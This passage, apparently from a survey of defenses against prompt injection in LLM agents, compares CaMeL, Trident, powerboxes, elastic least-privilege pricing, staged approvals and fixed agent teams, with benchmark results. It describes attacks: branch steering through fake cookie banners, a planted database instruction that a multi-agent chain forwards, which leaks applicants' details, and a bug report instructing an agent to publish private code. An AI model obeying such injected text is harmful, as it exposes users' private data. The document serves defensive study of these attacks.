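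In that test, a policy denial ended the run. A deployed system could instead ask the user to approve the blocked action, which *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as the current answer. Some of the lost tasks would then become approval requests. Both models tested were also well behind the best models of late 2026.

Newer models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without its policies, so their figures show only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. On 112 industrial tasks for a team of agents, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. The strongest models also needed less protection on the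 researchers' own multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 in 1.5% of cases and never against GPT-5.5. Those attacks are old, and stronger ones would probably succeed more often.

Planning in advance is harder still for an agent that works through a screen, because the planner doesn't know whether a cookie banner will appear or where a button will be. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a branch for each thing that might come up, and the reading model answered yes-or-no questions to determine which branch to follow. The average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. On 109 tasks that an ordinary agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the plan-first version completed 28% at the first attempt and 57% at least once in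 five attempts, but a user would need some way to tell which attempt had worked.

In these tests, the choice of planning model mattered more than the choice of model that operated the screen. CaMeL removes the need for a second planner to supervise the first, but the agent has to plan better than usual because it can't see the results of each step as it works.

An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. If the plan includes closing any cookie banner, an advertisement disguised as one can get the agent to click it and open the attacker's website, even though the agent is following its plan exactly. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tested two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking another model for a second opinion, and found attacks that got past each. Policies on individual calls help little here, for the same reason that a rule about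 clicking at certain coordinates is useless.

### When the text decides the plan

This design can't handle some tasks at all. In an example from *Trident*, a caterer's email about a team event contains an invoice and a few requests, and the user tells the agent to "take care of what it asks for" and pay from the team account. The planner can write a branch for an invoice but not for an unforeseen request.

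*Trident* introduces a benchmark for such tasks, named ReplanInject. In 43 of its 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on the text that contains the attack. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each system completed if a user granted every request it made. As described earlier, Progent updates its policy during the task, and FIDES hides untrusted text in variables.

| System | AgentDojo, no attack (GPT-4.1 / Sonnet 4.5) | ReplanInject, under attack (GPT-4.1 / Sonnet 4.5) |
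|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5 / 86.6 | 20.2 / 58.9 |
| CaMeL | 42.3 / 46.4 | 9.8 / 8.8 |
| Progent | 76.3 / 83.5 | 35.4 / 55.7 |
| FIDES, with approvals | 50.5 / 84.5 | 36.6 / 75.2 |
| Trident | 68.0 / 79.4 | 54.2 / 64.4 |

CaMeL stopped every attack on ReplanInject but completed fewer than one task in ten. Fixing the plan in advance was only part of the reason. Of its 1,099 failed runs with GPT-4.1, 574 ended when a policy denied a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. Another 377 failed because the reading model couldn't extract what the program needed. The benchmark fairly measures how CaMeL does on these tasks, but it is weak evidence of how common they are because it comes from the team behind the Trident system. In AgentDojo, about a fifth of the tasks (20 of 97) depend on data in this way.

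Trident lets the planning model receive a small amount of information from untrusted text. The planner can query the reading model if it fixes the possible answers in advance, and a monitor counts the bits of information the answer can carry. A question with n possible answers counts as log₂ n bits. Whether the caterer's email contains an invoice counts as one bit, and which of three approved suppliers sent it counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Open-ended values such as the invoice amount stay sealed, so the planner can pass them to a tool but can't read them.

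A third model writes the policy from the user's request before anyone reads the email, and the policy must stay within limits set by an administrator. In the example, the agent may make one payment of at most $5,000, to an account in the firm's supplier records. If the email gives new bank details for the caterer, a payment to the new account fails because that account isn't in those records.

*Trident* proves that if the planner can receive at most b bits in total, an attacker can choose among at most 2^b courses of action (with the user's decisions and the models' randomness held fixed). This bound is loose. The median run used 19 to 26 bits on answers, depending on the model, and 5 to 10 more on messages about whether a step had worked, while a limit of 24 bits already allows about 17 million courses of action. The main tests also set the limits too high to have any effect, so the good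 results came from the sealed values, the policies and the assumed user.

On the hardest tasks, the 18 where the text decides which actions to take, Trident completed between 22% and 41% of attacked runs. It worked nearly as well with less advance knowledge. When generic outer limits replaced the hand-written ones, allowing all reading and requiring a task policy or an approval for all writing, completion under attack with GPT-4.1 fell only from 54.2% to 52.5%, and the user had to answer slightly more requests.

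### Letting the user's choice carry the permission

A file chooser can grant a permission without anyone writing a policy. When a website asks for a photo, the browser opens a window that lists the user's files, and the website receives the one file that the user picks. The website can't draw that window or read the list. Security engineers call this kind of chooser a powerbox. It is a trusted component that can reach all the files but gives the program a reference only to the chosen one.

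This works like the `cat` example, except that the user picks the file in a window instead of typing its name on the command line. Miller and Shapiro mention the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its own window, respond to the mouse and perhaps save a game to a file that the player names. On an ordinary operating system of the time, it could also read the player's email. With a powerbox, the game could start with no access to files and still save to the one the player picks. The player has to pick a file anyway, so granting permission this way takes no extra effort and adds no separate requests for the player to tire of.

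Nobody has to predict which file the program will need, as long as the user recognises the right one when the window opens. The design cannot support software that finds things for itself, such as a program that searches all of a user's documents.

Finding things is much of what people want from an agent. A user who says "fix the build" expects the agent to work out which repository contains the fault. If the agent operates the chooser, the powerbox grants access to whatever the agent selects, and a stranger's bug report can influence that selection. The powerbox then protects no better than a token for all 50 repositories, because the agent could select any of them.

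The agent could instead suggest a repository and let the user confirm. This restores a human decision, but approval is weaker evidence of what the user wants than picking a file, because the user may only have seen nothing wrong with the suggestion, or not looked at it.

A single broad choice at the start works better. In Cowork, the user shares a folder once, and the agent can choose freely inside it. A short list of options can also help when the agent has to choose. Under Trident's payment rule, the caterer's email can influence which approved supplier gets paid but can't add a new one, so the worst wrong choice is a payment to a company the firm already deals with. This holds only while the supplier list is sound, and in Alhindi's invoice team the malicious email sometimes got an agent to change the list.

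### Barring and pricing combinations

A limit can also apply to the permissions an agent holds at one time, whatever it plans to do. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with few permissions and pays to hold more. The proposal is untested, and the numbers below come from a simulation with invented settings.

The agent's *baseline* is the access it always has, such as reading the issues of two public repositories. The agent's owner sets an outer boundary on what it may add. Each addition within that boundary is a *lease* that expires. In the example, a lease lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Leases, unlike the baseline, draw on a *budget* that refills slowly, and if the budget runs out, the agent drops back to its baseline. The *ceiling* is a list of combinations that the agent may never hold, whatever its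 budget. The main entry in the example is the combination that Meta warns against in its Rule of Two: untrusted text, private data, and a way to change things or send information out.

The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the agent would hold, the software that issues permissions multiplies the price by

1/(1 − φ).

With one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1/(2/3) = 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 1/(1/3) = 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, but the software refuses the request before calculating a price.

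Suppose the base price is 1 unit per minute for reading and 3 for writing, and the GitHub assistant has already read public issues, which count as untrusted text. Reading the public repository's code then costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Adding write access gives the agent a way to send information out, which raises the multiplier to 3, so holding both permissions costs (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute. An agent that reads for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for six minutes and gives both up, spends 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would cost 240 units.

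As under the Rule of Two, properties stay with the agent for the whole session, even after a lease ends. In a simulated attack, a bug report contains instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute. Each request uses more of its budget than the last, and the budget covers eight. The owner then receives a single request for 22 more, while the agent is supposed to be summarizing bug reports. The budget limits how much private code the agent holds and for how long, but the ceiling stops the theft by blocking the agent's attempt to open a public pull request.

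Checking the ceiling requires no search through possible plans. In the public project example, the agent can find the fault through either the build log or a private library. If it reads public issues and then the library, it can no longer push its fix, because that would complete the forbidden combination. The policy-writer doesn't have to notice the leak in advance, but the agent may get stuck. If the log is public, the prices give the agent a reason to take the safer route, since the log is priced at 1.5 units per minute and the library at 3.

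The main open question is whether agents would act on such prices. The closest evidence is the experiment with privilege labels on tools, where the labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. The design also relies on every tool being labelled correctly and on the issuing software controlling every route. If a tool keeps its own password, neither the price nor the ceiling reflects it. An attacker could drain the budget to block real work. A user who wants to move private code into a public project would need an exception from the owner. A budget is also a poor defence against theft, because a disclosure can take seconds, as Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge.

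### Holding effects for review, or undoing them

A badly chosen limit does less damage if someone can stop the agent's action before it takes effect, or reverse it afterwards. The GitHub assistant could put its fix in a pull request and leave the merge to the user. The user then has to judge one change, which is easier than predicting everything an agent might do with permission to alter the main code.

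Some effects happen before the review. A pull request on a public project publishes its contents at once, so any private code in it leaks before anyone reviews it. A push may also start an automatic workflow that runs the new code. Whoever designs the staging area therefore needs to know which effects it holds back. The same kind of knowledge about tools was missing when Claude Code allowed `ping`.

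*Trident* tests staged calls, which are outside the task's policy but within the outer limits. The monitor freezes each one and shows the user its exact arguments, with untrusted ones marked. If the user approves, only that call goes through. On ReplanInject, the system made about one approval request per attacked run, and only 6% to 9% of these showed the attacker's call. Attacks succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of runs if the user approved everything, and in none if the user refused every request that showed the attacker's call.

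No real users took part. If people let through dangerous calls as often as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of them, attacks would succeed roughly 3% to 4% of the time. Without any defence, they succeeded 68.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 12.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Staging helped a little, but most of the protection came earlier, because the planner proposed the attacker's call in fewer than 7% of attacked runs. Each run cost 10 to 24 cents, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 cents for an undefended agent.

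Methods for undoing an agent's actions are less well developed. Ordinary business software has standard methods, such as a refund that cancels a payment, or an order number that lets a shop ignore a repeated order. Zhou and Zhang explain why these don't always work for agents. Suppose an agent may buy one item and gets no reply from the shop. Conventional software would resend the order under the same number. An agent may instead split the order or try another shop, which could leave the user with two items. Zhou and Zhang suggest reserving part of the allowance before each purchase and holding it until the outcome is known. They list recovery across several services as an open challenge.

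Some losses can't be reversed. Revoking an agent's access stops future reading, but it doesn't recall an email that has arrived. One sensible approach is to allow reversible actions fairly freely and keep the tightest limits for the rest. Parkinson and colleagues similarly want any permission whose misuse can't be undone to be under the ceiling or to need approval at each use. The policy-writer then has to know whether each effect is reversible, but not which plan might lead to it.

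### Building an agent for one job

If an agent has a single fixed job, its designer can work out the permissions beforehand, as the developer of a phone app does. Alhindi built the invoice team on seL4 this way. The designer writes a short file that lists which tools each agent may use and which agents may hand work to one another. Software turns the file into a complete system, whose connections cannot change while the system runs.

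The result is too large to check by eye. The five agents and five tools become 22 isolated programs with 43 channels between them, and the full list of who holds what runs to 60,207 lines. Software can check it quickly by following every path along which text could travel. As with similar questions in the take-grant model, the answer is easy to compute and doesn't depend on what any AI model does.

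In exchange, the team can do only what its designer provided for. It handles incoming invoices, answers questions about past payments and registers new suppliers. It couldn't compare prices on the web, because it has no web tool. Making the team safe also removed some flexibility within its job. The program that replaced the email-reading agent works for invoices, where a few fields are enough. Alhindi notes that a team that has to summarise a customer's message would need the message itself, and would have to give up something elsewhere, either access to private data or the power to act.

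A company could build many such teams and send each request to the right one. Setting a limit would then mean choosing from a short list of grants that someone has already checked. The list would have to be fairly fine-grained, since in Noyan's test, limits set by department left far more access in place than limits set by task.

Some of the risk returns when one team's agent sends requests to another's. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent didn't follow the instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as its user's words and sent the applicants' details to the outside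 address.

The fix was to pass instructions and data through separate channels and have the interpreter reject any instruction containing data from a tool. Across five models on the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent had CaMeL on its own, and never with the separate channels. On the industrial tasks, the channels lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The guarantee covers teams arranged as a tree, where each agent takes instructions from only one other.

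Fixed agents lose less of their usefulness when the work is repetitive. An accounts office that handles the same few requests every day might lose little by using them, but a programmer whose next request could involve any of 50 repositories would lose much of the reason for having an agent. Alhindi's results don't show where most users fall between these two cases, because the results come from one team doing the job that Alhindi designed the agents for.
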